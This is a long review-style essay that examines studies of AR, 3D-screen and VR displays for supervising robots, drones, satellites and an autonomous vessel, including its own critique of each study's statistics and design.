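Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, asked whether people could plan their own work around a robot's. A patent application from the same group, *Augmented Reality Coordination Of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), describes the experiment in detail. Sixty people strung coloured beads for eight minutes at six workstations while a quadcopter flew between the same stations. When it came to a person's station, they had to step back two metres and wait for it to leave. Someone who knew where it was going could work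 elsewhere, so the experimenters measured how long each person waited in total.

Everyone wore a HoloLens, and each of five groups of 12 saw something different:

- NavPoints showed the drone's next three destinations as spheres joined by lines, with timers for its arrival and departure. Small spheres moved along the lines at the drone's future speed.
- Arrow showed an arrowhead flying the drone's route 15 seconds ahead of it and leaving a line behind.
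- Gaze covered the drone with a large eyeball that looked towards its next destination.
- Utilities showed a small radar fixed in the corner of the view, with the drone's current position but not its plan.
- The baseline group saw no graphics. The experimenters told them that the drone's front always pointed in its direction of flight.

People waited significantly less with NavPoints (p < 0.001), Arrow (p < 0.001) and Gaze (p = 0.003) than with the baseline, but not with Utilities (p = 0.104). They rated only NavPoints as significantly clearer than the baseline. One participant said the eyeball made the drone's direction fairly obvious but was unnerving, according to *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, VRROOM's reprint of an interview with Daniel Szafir, one of the researchers.

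The interview also describes two designs that the team dropped after pilot tests. Virtual walls around the drone's future path kept appearing and disappearing and cluttered the view. A path on the floor was easy to follow but left out the drone's height. NavPoints was also too cluttered when it showed the whole route, so the final version showed only three destinations.

The baseline group did not see the plan on any display, so the experiment can't separate the value of knowing the plan from the value of seeing it in AR. A list of the next three stations on a wall screen might have saved as much time. The Utilities group had AR graphics without a plan and gained no clear benefit, which suggests that the plan mattered more than the headset. But with only 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

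Szafir prefers AR to a tablet because a tablet makes people look back and forth between the screen and the robot. Some evidence for this comes from another experiment in the patent application, in which 48 people flew a drone by hand to photograph targets on a wall. Those who used an iPad crashed 2.17 times on average, compared with 0.25 to 0.67 times for three AR designs. But the most accurate photographs came from the design that fixed the drone's video in the corner of the view (81%, compared with 63% and 67% for the designs anchored to the drone and 31% for the iPad). Keeping the picture in the headset may therefore have mattered more than anchoring it to the drone. The iPad group also steered with a touchscreen while the others used a game controller, which could explain some of the crashes.

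*Seeing Thru Walls* (Gu, 2021) tested more directly whether showing a robot's plan helps. Eighteen people fetched objects from around a T-junction while a robot moved around out of sight, and an AR headset showed its position through the wall. Adding an arrow for the robot's planned direction worked better than showing its position alone. Both conditions used AR, so the headset can't explain the difference. The result doesn't show whether the same arrow would have worked as well on a phone.

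A plan can sometimes be drawn in place without a headset. Coovert, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Spatial Augmented Reality as a Method for a Mobile Robot to Communicate Intended Movement*, found that arrows and a simplified map projected by a robot were effective for signalling its next move. Everyone nearby can see a projection, not just someone wearing a headset. Rosen and colleagues point out that projectors need controlled lighting and that objects can block the beam. Projectors also can't easily draw a path in mid-air, which is a much bigger problem for robot arms and drones than for a cart on a warehouse floor.

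### Newer studies

More recent work has extended these experiments more than repeated them. In a 2026 study, researchers at New York University and Bowling Green State University overlaid a robot's destination, route and safety zone on an Android phone's camera view. According to NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*, 58 people viewed a series of these scenes and answered questions about the robot's goal, obstacles and safe places to stand. They scored 86.5% on average, and more than 96% said that the graphics improved their understanding. The university reports that people became significantly better at anticipating the robot, but gives no score for people without the overlay. The 86.5% average shows that the graphics were readable but not how much they helped, since some of the questions might have been easy without them.

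*ROS2MR* (2026), which connects the newer ROS 2 software to mixed-reality displays of planned paths, still cites the 32-person experiment by Rosen and colleagues as evidence of an advantage over a desktop. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) is better designed to separate the effect of the display from the effect of knowing the plan. It includes both AR and VR and shows the arm's future position in every condition, so, as in the trial by Qu and colleagues, a difference between the displays can't be explained by only one group knowing the plan.

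### A floor divided between person and robot

An overlay can also show people where they may walk, though some will ignore it. In *Human Non-Compliance with Robot Spatial Ownership Communicated via Augmented Reality* (Chang, Luebbers and colleagues, 2023), 20 people collected toy blocks from bins around a room where a quadcopter was flying. A HoloLens 2 headset displayed the floor as 15 squares, each 1.5 metres wide. Red squares belonged to the quadcopter, blue ones to the person and yellow ones to nobody. Participants were told to walk only on blue squares. Half shared the floor with the quadcopter, and half took turns with it.

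Partway through, when the participant reached one of the far bins, the experimenters deliberately removed the blue path back for 60 seconds and turned most of the floor red, while the drone just hovered. Five of the 20 participants (25%) walked back across the forbidden squares. Two of them were sharing the floor with the drone and three were taking turns with it. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%.

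Chang and colleagues interpret this as dangerous over-trust. The participants' explanations suggest, more specifically, that they trusted their own reading of the robot over the display. One could see that the way was clear, another assumed a software glitch, and a third expected to outrun the drone. Ignoring the display would be sensible if it had frozen, but dangerous if the robot were about to move. The red squares didn't show the reason for the restriction, so the participants couldn't tell which situation they were in. Eleven of the 20 wanted to know more about the robot's intentions, priorities or planning. Showing its next route might have persuaded them to wait, or it might have made them more confident about cutting across.

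All 20 participants agreed that they had felt safe, including those who broke the rule. Four worked at the assembly table with their backs to the drone. People who thought the robot more intelligent also looked for it less often while on the grid. Chang and colleagues suggest that making a robot seem more intelligent could reduce mental load. This is a poor way to save effort in oversight, because people who check less often will take longer to notice a robot that has left its area.

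The study had no group without AR, because the researchers considered that too dangerous. So it can't show whether the coloured floor made people more or less careful.

### Changes that a robot has found

A robot can also share what it notices around it. *Enabling Situational Awareness via Augmented Reality of Autonomous Robot-Based Environmental Change Detection* (Reardon, Gregory and colleagues, 2020) presents a system built for a ground robot on patrol. The robot measures its surroundings with lidar, which times reflected laser pulses to produce a cloud of 3D points. According to Tech Briefs' *Robot Detects and Shares Changes in 3D in Real Time*, the robot compares the new cloud with an earlier one and sends any differences to a teammate's AR glasses, which show them immediately. The robot is good at detecting changes in shape but worse than a person at judging whether they matter.

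The team tried two robots with different equipment to see how the density of the point cloud affected the display. A sparse cloud might show that there is something new by a door but not whether it is a bag or a bin. Reardon and Gregory (2022) later ran several user studies to examine what affects how people understand the displayed changes. As with other highlighting, the wearer may assume that an unmarked street hasn't changed.

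The patrol robot also had to work outside a laboratory. Most academic research on mixed reality for human–robot teams relies on external lab equipment to line up the person and the robot, according to the U.S. Army's *Army robo-teammate can detect, share 3-D changes in real-time*. Walker's and Chang's drone experiments both used motion-capture cameras around the room, so their overlays were probably better aligned than they would be on a construction site or a street, and the benefits may be smaller there.

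### When the robot departs from its displayed plan

These experiments are fairly good evidence that people can read and use a robot's plan shown in AR. To conclude that they will oversee the robot better, we also need to know what happens when it doesn't follow the displayed plan.

| Study | AR display | Did the comparison group see the plan? | Did the robot depart from what the display showed? |
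|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen and colleagues | HoloLens | Yes, on a monitor, but not when watching the moving arm | No, the arm stayed still |
| Walker and colleagues | HoloLens | No | No, the display controlled the drone |
| Chang and colleagues | HoloLens 2 | No group without AR | No |
| NYU Tandon | Android phone | No comparison reported | None reported |

In the bead experiment, the drone had practically no way to depart from the route shown, because the graphics and the flight came from the same list of destinations. The headset software moved an invisible virtual drone along a fixed route and continually sent its position to the system that flew the real one. This was a sensible way to test whether people understood the graphics, but it meant that believing them was always right.

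Robots depart from the displayed path when a wheel slips, a gust pushes a drone sideways, or the robot replans around a pedestrian before the headset receives the new path. The software that reports the plan may also be separate from the software that controls the motors, so a fault could leave the headset showing one route while the robot follows another. An operator who sees only the planned path gets no warning of these deviations.

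An overlay could help people notice such a departure, because they can compare the robot's movement with the line. Without the line, a robot that turns left looks normal unless the operator knows it should turn right. But the overlay could also make a departure harder to notice. People may watch the path ahead instead of the robot, like the pilots who missed an aircraft on the runway, or they may stop checking after the robot has followed its line many times. None of these experiments measured which effect is larger.

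A small change to the existing tests would make them suitable. The robot would follow its displayed route on most trials and leave it without warning on a few. One group would see the route in a headset, another would see it on a tablet, and a third would see only the robot. The experimenters would record how often and how soon people pressed stop, and how often they stopped a robot that was behaving correctly. The first departure would have to be unexpected, like the obstacle in the runway tests.

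Software could do part of this checking by measuring the distance between the planned and actual positions and raising an alarm when it exceeds, say, 20 centimetres. The operator would then only have to decide whether the deviation was dangerous. But the actual position must come from something other than the robot's own estimate. If that estimate is half a metre out, the robot can report that it is on its path while it drives into a shelf. A ceiling camera would detect the error, and a wearer might notice it by looking at the robot instead of the line.

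## A search-and-rescue robot watched through AR glasses or on a phone

Eye tracking can show whether someone wearing AR glasses is looking at a robot, at the graphics drawn around it or at the rest of the room. Qu and colleagues at Duke University used it in a trial published in September 2026. Thirty people worked in a cluttered room alongside a robot dog, half with AR glasses and half with a map on a phone. Those with the glasses were better at perceiving where the robot was, though this result depends heavily on a single question. They were no better at understanding or predicting its movements, and no more aware of what else was happening in the room.

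### The same map in the hand and in the glasses

The trial imitated a search-and-rescue mission. A Unitree Go2 robot moved around the room scanning for places that needed attention, and the displays marked these places. Participants walked from one place to the next, between tables and chairs, and solved a word search at each. As they walked, they had to find their own way, keep clear of the robot and watch for hazards.

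Fifteen people, assigned at random, used a Magic Leap 2 headset. It displayed the red floor arrows for the robot's path, the sphere above the robot, and a path to the wearer's next station. When the robot was out of view, an indicator pointed towards it. The small map in the corner of the view turned with the wearer. The other 15 people had the same map on a Google Pixel 7 phone. It showed their next station, the route to it, and the robot's position and path.

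The AR group therefore had most of the information twice, on the map and in the room. The comparison was fair in content, but the trial tested graphics in the room as an addition to the map, not as a replacement for it.

The phone group also wore the headset, which tracked their eyes and position and blanked their view when it was time for questions. This was good experimental practice, because otherwise only the AR group would have had a narrowed and darkened view. According to Magic Leap's *Product Specification* (2025), the lenses let through at most 20% of the light. Qu and colleagues add that the visor leaves about 108 degrees of clear view along the diagonal, well below normal vision. They point out that protective gear also restricts a rescuer's view. But a rescuer using a phone would not look through dark lenses. Without them, the phone group might have noticed more of the room, and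 AR might have compared less well.

### Eighteen questions in three pauses

Three times, while participants were walking between stations, the researchers paused everything for a round of six SAGAT questions. They arranged a different hazard for each pause:

- A remote-controlled car came out from behind a table and crossed the participant's path while the robot was heading towards them.
- The participant rounded a corner formed by chairs and faced an obstacle at head height. The robot was passing under a table in the other half of the room.
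- A researcher walked in looking at a phone, while the robot moved along the edge of a nearby table.

After the car appeared, the questions were roughly these:

| Level of awareness | Robot | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Where was it in relation to you? | Which way was the car moving? |
| Comprehension | Was it getting closer or further away? | Was the car heading into your path? |
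| Prediction | Could it hit you if you stood still? | Would the car pass in front of you or behind you? |

In the other pauses, participants had to say whether they would need to duck, whether they or the robot was closer to the next task, and what the newcomer would bump into first.

Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would get about half of them right, which makes a real difference between displays harder to detect. Only three questions measured each level of robot awareness, and two of those at the prediction level were the same: which part of the room would the robot go to next?

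### Better at locating the robot

The groups differed most clearly after the car appeared, when 13 of the 15 AR users knew where the robot was in relation to them, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. They did not differ significantly on the other two questions about perceiving the robot. Qu and colleagues think those questions were poor tests, because it was fairly easy to tell whether the robot was in the other half of the room, and in the last pause it was close enough to hear.

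The researchers analysed all 540 answers together with a logistic regression that allows for some people being better at such questions than others. A display or type of question with coefficient β multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^β. When they analysed only the robot questions, AR had a β of 1.43 for perception, which makes the odds about 4.2 times those with the phone. Someone with a 50% chance of being right with the phone would have about an 81% chance with AR. For prediction, AR's β was 1.78 lower, at −0.35, which makes the odds about 0.7 times those with the phone. This slight advantage for the phone is estimated too imprecisely to mean much.

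The evidence for better perception is also weaker than it first appears. The effect in the robot-only analysis fell just short of significance (p = 0.065). The significant result that the paper emphasises (p = 0.028) comes from a model of all the questions, which tests whether AR helped more with perceiving the robot than with perceiving the surroundings. That difference could arise partly because AR users did slightly worse on the surroundings.

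AR made no significant difference to awareness of the surroundings at any level (p > 0.20 throughout) or on any of the nine individual questions. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If AR raised the share of right answers at one level from 47% to 67%, a simple comparison with 15 people per group and three questions each would detect the difference only about half the time.

The headset drew the robot's next few metres on the floor, but the phone map also showed the robot's path, which may be why AR didn't improve prediction. In the experiment by Rosen and colleagues, AR did beat a monitor that showed the same plan, but participants there could study a motionless robot arm with nothing else to do, while those at Duke were walking through a room full of obstacles. The wording of the questions may also matter. A graphic in the wearer's own view seems well suited to "where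 is the robot in relation to me?", and a map seems better for "which part of the room will it go to next?" This is a guess, and three questions per level are too few to check it.

The two groups gave their displays similar ratings. Average usability was 84.2 out of 100 for AR and 79.2 for the phone (p = 0.38). None of the six NASA-TLX workload ratings differed significantly (p ≥ 0.31). Mental demand was slightly lower with AR (58.0 against 60.3), while frustration was higher (39.0 against 30.7). AR users spent 73 seconds walking between the stations, and phone users spent 82 (p = 0.40).

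AR users also felt they paid more attention to the room than phone users did. On a scale from 0 ("all on the interface") to 100 ("all on the physical world"), AR users rated their attention at 41 on average and phone users rated theirs at 28 (p = 0.06). AR users were also somewhat more confident that they would notice unexpected changes, at 3.0 out of 5 compared with 2.5 (p = 0.09). Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, they are a little worrying, because the AR users did no better on the questions about their surroundings.

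### Where people looked

The eye-tracking data help explain why AR users could feel more attentive to the room without knowing more about it. A fixation is a pause of a fraction of a second in which the eyes rest on one point before jumping to another. Qu and colleagues had recordings for 28 people, after hardware problems with the first two participants.

| Share of fixation time | Phone group | AR group |
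|---|---|---|
| Phone screen or AR minimap | 64.7% | 35.0% |
| Physical surroundings | 29.4% | 29.8% |
| Graphics anchored in the room | None shown | 28.3% |

The AR group's share of fixation time on the map was about 30 percentage points lower than the phone group's share on the phone. Nearly all of the difference went to the arrows, paths and other graphics in the room, and almost none to the room itself. AR users had their heads up, but much of the time they were still looking at the interface.

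The result is less clear for dwell time, a broader measure of how long the gaze stays in an area. Phone users spent 39.5% of the time looking at the physical surroundings, and AR users spent 33.3% (p = 0.17). The data don't suggest that AR made people look at the room more, but they don't show that the two groups looked at it equally either.

The result also depends on whether anchored graphics, such as floor arrows, count as part of the surroundings or as virtual content. Qu and colleagues first counted them as part of the surroundings because earlier research suggested that people can switch between the graphics and the surroundings with little effort. Under that classification, AR users devoted much more attention to the surroundings than phone users did. When the researchers counted the graphics as virtual content, that advantage disappeared, and AR users were more likely to switch from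 the room to virtual content than phone users were to switch from the room to the phone.

Neither classification can be quite right. The eye tracker records the direction of gaze, and software works out which virtual object lies in that direction. Someone looking toward a red arrow may also be seeing the floor beneath it, or may be looking at a chair leg behind it. But people didn't answer the questions about the room better, as they should have if they were learning much about it while looking at the arrows.

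An earlier trial from the same laboratory also links missed events to virtual content. In *Will You Be Aware?*, Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated bleeding and vomiting while people performed chest compressions on a mannequin, guided by a Magic Leap 2 headset. Among the 30 volunteers, loss of awareness was associated with more fixation on the virtual content, according to the laboratory's announcement, *New Publication* (I3T Lab, 2025). This correlation is consistent with attentional tunnelling, but people who had already lost track of the emergency may instead have turned to the graphics for help.

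### Did faster eye movements make the difference?

AR users also moved their eyes more actively. Just before the pause with the car, they averaged 2.48 fixations per second, compared with 1.93 for phone users. Their saccades, the jumps between fixations, were longer (5.3 degrees versus 3.9) and faster (189 degrees per second versus 168). Qu and colleagues tested whether saccade speed explained why more AR users knew where the robot was.

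They used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the display into an indirect part, which passes through saccade speed, and a direct part, which doesn't:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

0.428 ≈ 0.289 + 0.138

Among the people with eye data, AR users were about 43 percentage points more likely to locate the robot correctly. Saccade speed accounted for about 14 of those points, and the other 29 remained after the analysis controlled for it.

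The researchers estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. A computer drew 28 people at random from the original 28, allowing repeats, and redid the calculation. It repeated this process 10,000 times. The 95% interval for the indirect effect ran from 0.003 to 0.382. It excludes zero, which is the usual test, but its lower end is only 0.3 of a percentage point. Saccade speed could therefore account for anywhere from almost none of AR's advantage to most of it.

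Qu and colleagues go too far in calling this full mediation. They do so because the direct effect was no longer significant once they allowed for saccade speed (p = 0.114), but that effect is still twice the size of the indirect one, and with 28 people even a difference of 29 points can easily fail to reach significance. *Mediators of Physical Activity on Neurocognitive Function*, a review of exercise research, cites recommendations of at least 50 to 100 people for detecting a small-to-moderate mediation effect with bootstrapping. Saying that saccade speed explains a third of the benefit would not be much safer, because such proportions are unstable with fewer than 500 participants, according to *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*.

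The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The indirect effect should equal AR's effect on saccade speed multiplied by the effect of speed on the chance of a right answer. The paper gives the effect of speed as 0.006 per degree per second. The group averages differ by 21 degrees per second, but the mediation analysis uses a difference of 29. These differences give indirect effects of 0.13 and 0.17, and the reported value, 0.138, is between them.

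The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. The researchers randomly assigned people to displays, but they could not assign saccade speed. A participant who is keeping track of the robot has to look back and forth between it and the way ahead, so tracking the robot may cause fast saccades rather than result from them. Longer saccades are also faster, so the speed may only reflect that AR put useful things further apart than a phone screen does. The measurement is coarse too, because a saccade of 5.3 degrees at 189 degrees per second lasts about 28 milliseconds, and the headset recorded gaze only once every 17 milliseconds.

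### How much depends on a few answers

The comparison of 13 right answers with seven is the most concrete result in the trial, so it is worth checking how easily it could have come about by chance. Altogether 20 of the 30 people were right. If the display made no difference, we would expect ten right and five wrong answers in each group. The chi-square test that Qu and colleagues used adds up the squared differences from these expected numbers, each divided by the expected number:

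χ² = 3²/10 + 3²/10 + 3²/5 + 3²/5 = 5.4

That gives p = 0.02, but the chi-square test relies on an approximation that works best with larger samples. Parab and Bhalerao (2010), in *Choosing statistical test*, recommend Fisher's exact test for small samples and chi-square for those above about 60. Fisher's test considers every way 20 right answers could be split between two groups of 15 and adds up the probabilities of the splits that are at least as unlikely as the one observed. It gives p = 0.0502, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

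Fisher's test may be too strict here, since *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI, notes that it is conservative and can miss real differences. But the result is borderline with either test. If one of the 13 AR users had answered wrongly, even the chi-square test would have given p = 0.06.

This question was also one of twelve that Qu and colleagues tested separately, three about the robot and nine about the surroundings. If AR had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 46%. For the three robot questions alone, it would be about 14%. The common Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With three tests the threshold becomes 0.017, so a p-value of 0.02 would not be significant.

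The finding is still plausible. A sphere over the robot should help people know where it is, and the estimate from all three perception questions is in the same direction. But the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 40-point gap between 13 and seven runs from about 6 to 64 percentage points, so AR might help a great deal or hardly at all.

The trial provides limited evidence about oversight. A researcher steered the robot by hand along a fixed route and timed the word searches so that the robot would be in the right place for each pause. This made the sessions comparable, but the robot made no decisions of its own, and the trial did not test whether anyone would notice a fault and stop it.

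### Fewer graphics or more practice

Qu and colleagues advise designers to use conformal overlays more sparingly, at least with current optical see-through headsets. The researchers had already adjusted the brightness of the graphics and avoided unnecessary movement in them. They hoped people would follow the paths out of the corner of their eye while scanning for hazards, but people looked straight at the paths more than intended.

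This may seem to conflict with the advantage that Fadden and colleagues found for conformal graphics in aircraft displays. Qu and colleagues argue that the evidence for conformal graphics comes mainly from simulators, where a computer draws both the graphics and the scene. In a real room, the graphics stood out from everything else, so people may have treated them as something separate to watch. Qu and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, replacing the continuous path with occasional signs at important turns, which would leave people free to look around in between.

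However, anchored graphics may not be the main problem. In the Duke trial, people spent more time looking at the small map fixed in the corner than at all the anchored graphics together, so removing the floor path could simply send them back to the map. *Scene Awareness While Using Multiple Navigation Aids in AR Search* (Kumaran, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also found more trouble with a screen-fixed display. In that study, 24 people searched an indoor space of about 208 square metres for virtual gems and were then asked which other objects had been there. They remembered fewer of the objects when a radar was always on than when they had no aid (p = 0.002). Arrows anchored in the room made no significant difference. *The Impact of Navigation Aids on Search Performance and Object Recall*, a 2023 study by the same group, found that people looked outside the display area less often when a compass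 or radar stayed fixed in view. It may be sensible to use fewer graphics of both kinds.

Letting people turn the graphics off is unlikely to be enough. When Kumaran and colleagues gave 24 participants that choice, eight left both aids on for the whole task, even though some said they barely used the arrows. The researchers had deliberately made the arrows unstable in some trials. They suggest that software should adapt the cues to the situation.

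Another possibility is to keep the graphics but stop them from blocking the view. *ARTOO-DARTU* (Fronk et al., 2026) tested software for this in a simulated warehouse task with a robot. The software significantly reduced the impact of obstructive graphics, and participants preferred to have it. This could help someone see a box behind an arrow, but it would not necessarily help someone who is concentrating too hard on the arrow to notice the box.

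Qu and colleagues also hypothesize that experienced users will follow the graphics with peripheral vision and have more attention for the room. Six of their AR users had never worn optical see-through glasses, and the other nine had done so only once or twice. The researchers propose long-term studies to test the hypothesis, and stress that rescuers could train with the interface before relying on it.

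A different kind of AR provides a little evidence for this. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) followed people with low vision who used an AR phone app to find their way outdoors for a week. Eight said that it divided their attention between the screen and their surroundings, and some felt less safe because they noticed fewer of the hazards that the app didn't mark. Five rated the app as less distracting over the week, but they may have got used to the distraction without noticing more hazards. Six suggested smart glasses as a remedy, though the Duke results give some reason to doubt that glasses would be enough.

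To find out whether practice frees attention, researchers could have one group use AR and another use a phone for several weeks, and test both groups' awareness of the room at the start and end. If both groups improved equally, they would have become better at the task rather than at looking past the graphics. The final test would need new hazards so that participants wouldn't expect them.

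## An autonomous satellite watched on graphs, on a 3D screen and in virtual reality

Operators cannot stand beside a satellite, so they have to watch it work in a computed scene. The same scene can appear on a monitor or in a VR headset, which makes satellites a good subject for separating the effect of 3D graphics from that of immersion. Buchner and colleagues made this comparison with 33 people. Those who saw a 3D scene understood and predicted the mission better than those who saw graphs. Showing the scene in a headset brought no further improvement, and people in the headset missed more of the routine values they had to watch.

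### Drawing a possible collision

In the simulated mission, a working satellite called the servicer approaches a dead, tumbling one to inspect it. It starts on a parallel orbit, then fires its thrusters and enters a path that spirals around the dead satellite. The dead satellite's exact position is unknown because it has no power or radio to report it. The servicer's position also becomes uncertain after the thrusters fire, because they may push slightly too hard, too weakly or in the wrong direction.

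A small error in speed grows into a large error in position. If the servicer moves one centimetre per second faster than planned, it will be 36 metres from its expected position after an hour, ignoring the effects of orbital motion. Later sensor readings reduce the uncertainty about both satellites and change the estimated risk of collision.

The 3D scene showed the servicer's possible future positions as a blue tube along its predicted orbit, wider where the position was less certain. A transparent ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the dead satellite marked where it might be. The software highlighted any overlap between the two shapes, which meant that a collision was possible. The highlight was yellow if another sensor reading was on its way and red if no more information would come. Its colour did not show how likely a collision was.

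The graph group saw the servicer's motion relative to the dead satellite in two-dimensional views, within the plane of the orbit and out of it, and had to combine the views in their heads. The 3D-screen group saw the scene on a monitor, with the text outside it. The VR group wore a Meta Quest headset and could turn their heads, pan, zoom or jump to another viewpoint. Everyone in this group chose to sit in a swivel chair.

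Buchner and colleagues designed the VR display first and then adapted it for the monitors. Student volunteers tried successive versions until they rated every aspect of the display's readability and controls positively. If the design process favoured any display, it was probably VR.

### Better answers with 3D, but not with the headset

The simulation ran 15 times faster than real time, so a run of about eight minutes covered two hours in orbit. Participants trained with slides, a quiz and two practice runs, then monitored seven runs. Two of the 35 people who enrolled did not show that they understood the task, which left 11 for each display.

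Participants had to make 15 to 21 spoken callouts per run, which measured their perception. The experimenter also asked two live questions three times per run, so a person's comprehension and prediction scores are each based on about 21 answers.

| Average score | Graphs | 3D screen | VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (all callouts) | 83.4% | 78.8% | 71.8% |
| Fuel and battery callouts | 78.2% | 71.4% | 59.9% |
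| Time-to-event callouts | 86.6% | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| Comprehension | 78.4% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Prediction | 74.4% | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 40.3 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Usability, 0 to 100 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 61.8 |

Compared with the graphs, the 3D screen improved comprehension by 11 percentage points (p = 0.011) and prediction by 8 (p = 0.023), or roughly two more right answers out of 21 on each. The VR group also did significantly better than the graph group on both measures (p = 0.041 and p = 0.044).

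The VR group scored about two points lower than the 3D-screen group on comprehension and one point lower on prediction. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 11 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, run from 9 points lower with the headset to 5 points higher on comprehension, and from 7 points lower to 5 points higher on prediction.

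The benefit of 3D graphics probably depends on what the operator needs to know. The scene showed sunlight falling on the satellites, so people could see whether the servicer was in the sun. A 3D model seems much less useful for judging whether there will be enough fuel for the next burn. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by comparing the displays question by question.

Workload (p = 0.61) and usability (p = 0.39) did not differ significantly between displays. Buchner and colleagues suggest that monitoring is already undemanding, which leaves little room for a display to reduce workload. Participants also used only one display each, so they had nothing to compare it with. Those who used VR missed the most callouts but tended to rate their display highest for helping them understand the uncertainty about the servicer. The differences in these ratings fell just short of significance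 (p = 0.069).

### Labels that moved with the satellites

In the VR display, a screen-fixed panel listed the distance between the satellites, how fast it was changing and the time to the next event. The fuel and battery levels appeared beside the servicer and moved with it. The designers kept them off the panel because too much text there would hide the scene and weaken the sense of immersion. On the two monitor displays, all the text stayed in one place.

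The VR group made 59.9% of their fuel and battery callouts in time (the paper's table prints "5992", without the decimal point), significantly less than with the 3D screen (p = 0.016) or the graphs (p < 0.005). The time to the next event stayed in one place on every display, and callouts of it did not differ significantly between displays (p = 0.10).

Buchner and colleagues explain this with the SEEV model, which predicts where people look from four things: how much an item stands out (salience), how hard it is to look at (effort), how often it is likely to change (expectancy) and how much it matters (value). A moving label stands out less and takes more effort to find. People can learn to glance at a fixed readout every few seconds without searching for it, but they can't do this with a label that keeps moving. If they have turned to look elsewhere in the scene, the label may be out of view.

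This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of movement, because only the VR display had moving labels. Fuel and battery were also harder to track on all three displays. The battery charges and drains as the satellite passes in and out of sunlight, and the fuel drops during burns. Any other disadvantage of the headset, such as less readable text, might have affected these two callouts most.

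The VR group also had the lowest average on the fixed values, and that difference may be real even though it wasn't significant. The VR group scored 11.5 points lower than the 3D-screen group on the moving values and 4.0 points lower on the fixed ones. The gap was therefore about 7 points larger for the moving values, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −2 to 17 if we treat the two kinds of callout as independent. The moving labels probably lowered scores somewhat, but the headset itself may account for part of the loss.

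A follow-up study could settle this by swapping the layouts, so that the fuel and battery levels are on the fixed panel in VR and attached to the servicer on the monitor. If movement is the problem, the headset group should do better than before and the monitor group should do worse. That would mean the loss came from the layout, which designers can change, rather than from VR itself.

The VR group perceived less than the 3D-screen group but did about as well on comprehension and prediction, even though those levels are supposed to build on perception. This may be because perception was scored by callouts, which people had to make within two seconds and without a prompt, whereas the other two levels were scored by questions, which people could take when they were ready and then look for the answer. Those in VR could find the fuel level when asked about it, but were less likely to notice unprompted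 that it had passed a mark. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because an operator has to notice without a prompt when a battery starts to drain too fast.

Buchner and colleagues advise keeping the most critical values, and those that need constant monitoring, in a fixed part of a VR display. The same reasoning probably applies to AR labels that float above robots. Attaching a graphic to an object makes sense when the graphic's location is part of the information, as with an arrow on a robot's path. A battery level of 40% means the same thing wherever it appears, so attaching it to the satellite mainly shows which satellite it belongs to.

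Labels on the satellites become useful when there are many satellites. A fixed panel has room for the fuel and battery levels of one servicer, but 20 servicers would need 40 numbers. Designers could leave the full set of labels on the satellites and use the panel only for values outside their normal range. Buchner and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would need software to recognise the abnormal values.

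### From watching to intervening

The participants came from around a university campus and had a median age of 25. Their knowledge of orbital mechanics ranged from little to a fair amount. The analysis allowed for this difference, but it couldn't show how professional controllers would perform. People who have read telemetry graphs for years might gain less from a 3D scene, or need time to get used to it.

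The seven runs also added up to only about an hour of monitoring, with breaks for questionnaires, while a controller's shift lasts much longer. No participant reported nausea, but Buchner and colleagues did not measure eye strain or fatigue, which would matter more over several hours. The compressed timescale also made the callouts harder than in a real mission, since the two-second limit corresponded to 30 seconds in orbit.

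Participants in this experiment could not change what the satellite did. *Influence of Display Designs on Spaceflight Supervisory Control for Operations and Training* (Buchner, 2025) reports a further experiment, with the same three categories of display, in which participants could. They performed better with 3D graphics than with a traditional display and found them more useful, but VR again added no benefit. This extends the earlier result from what operators know to how well they act.

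VR did look promising for training. In another of Buchner's experiments, it improved people's comprehension during later operations and their ratings of usability. A headset might therefore help someone learn how two satellites move around each other, even if they later work at a monitor.

In some experiments where people controlled a machine by hand, they also finished faster in VR than with a monitor. Buchner and colleagues cite one in which people operated a robotic arm and another in which they captured objects with an underwater robot. These tasks require people to judge depth continually as they move the machine. Someone supervising a satellite, however, mostly has to decide whether a planned manoeuvre is safe, and a 3D scene on a monitor may show enough depth for that.

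### An autonomous vessel among islands

Mårten Lager and Elin Topp compared a 2D screen, a 3D screen and VR for supervising a small autonomous vessel in *Remote supervision of an autonomous surface vehicle using virtual reality* (2019). The work is also part of Lager's 2019 thesis, *Smart Technologies for Unmanned Surface Vessels*. Lager and Topp designed the displays for a radio link of about 10 kilobits per second, far too slow for video. The vessel sends its position, the tracks of the ships it detects and a small photograph of a ship every 10 seconds. The operator's computer builds the rest of the scene from sea charts. As with the monitor in Rosen and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, an obstacle that the sensors miss won't appear, however realistic the scene looks.

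The 2D screen showed a chart with north at the top, nearby ships and a strip of photographs. In the 3D versions, people could look out from the vessel, follow it from above or enter a virtual room with a large chart. The VR version used an HTC Vive headset, and the 3D-screen version ran on a laptop.

Sixteen people, mainly from Lund University and the shipyard Saab Kockums, supervised a simulated vessel as it followed a set route through an archipelago. Each used the 2D screen and one of the 3D versions, so presumably eight people tried each 3D version. They had to report dangers and keep track of the closest ships. They were also supposed to photograph islands in spare moments, and the researchers used this task as an indirect measure of mental load.

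| Average score | 2D screen | 3D screen | VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision dangers reported | 26.8% | 61.5% | 74.0% |
| Grounding dangers reported | 42.2% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Closest ships identified | 33.6% | 64.1% | 68.8% |
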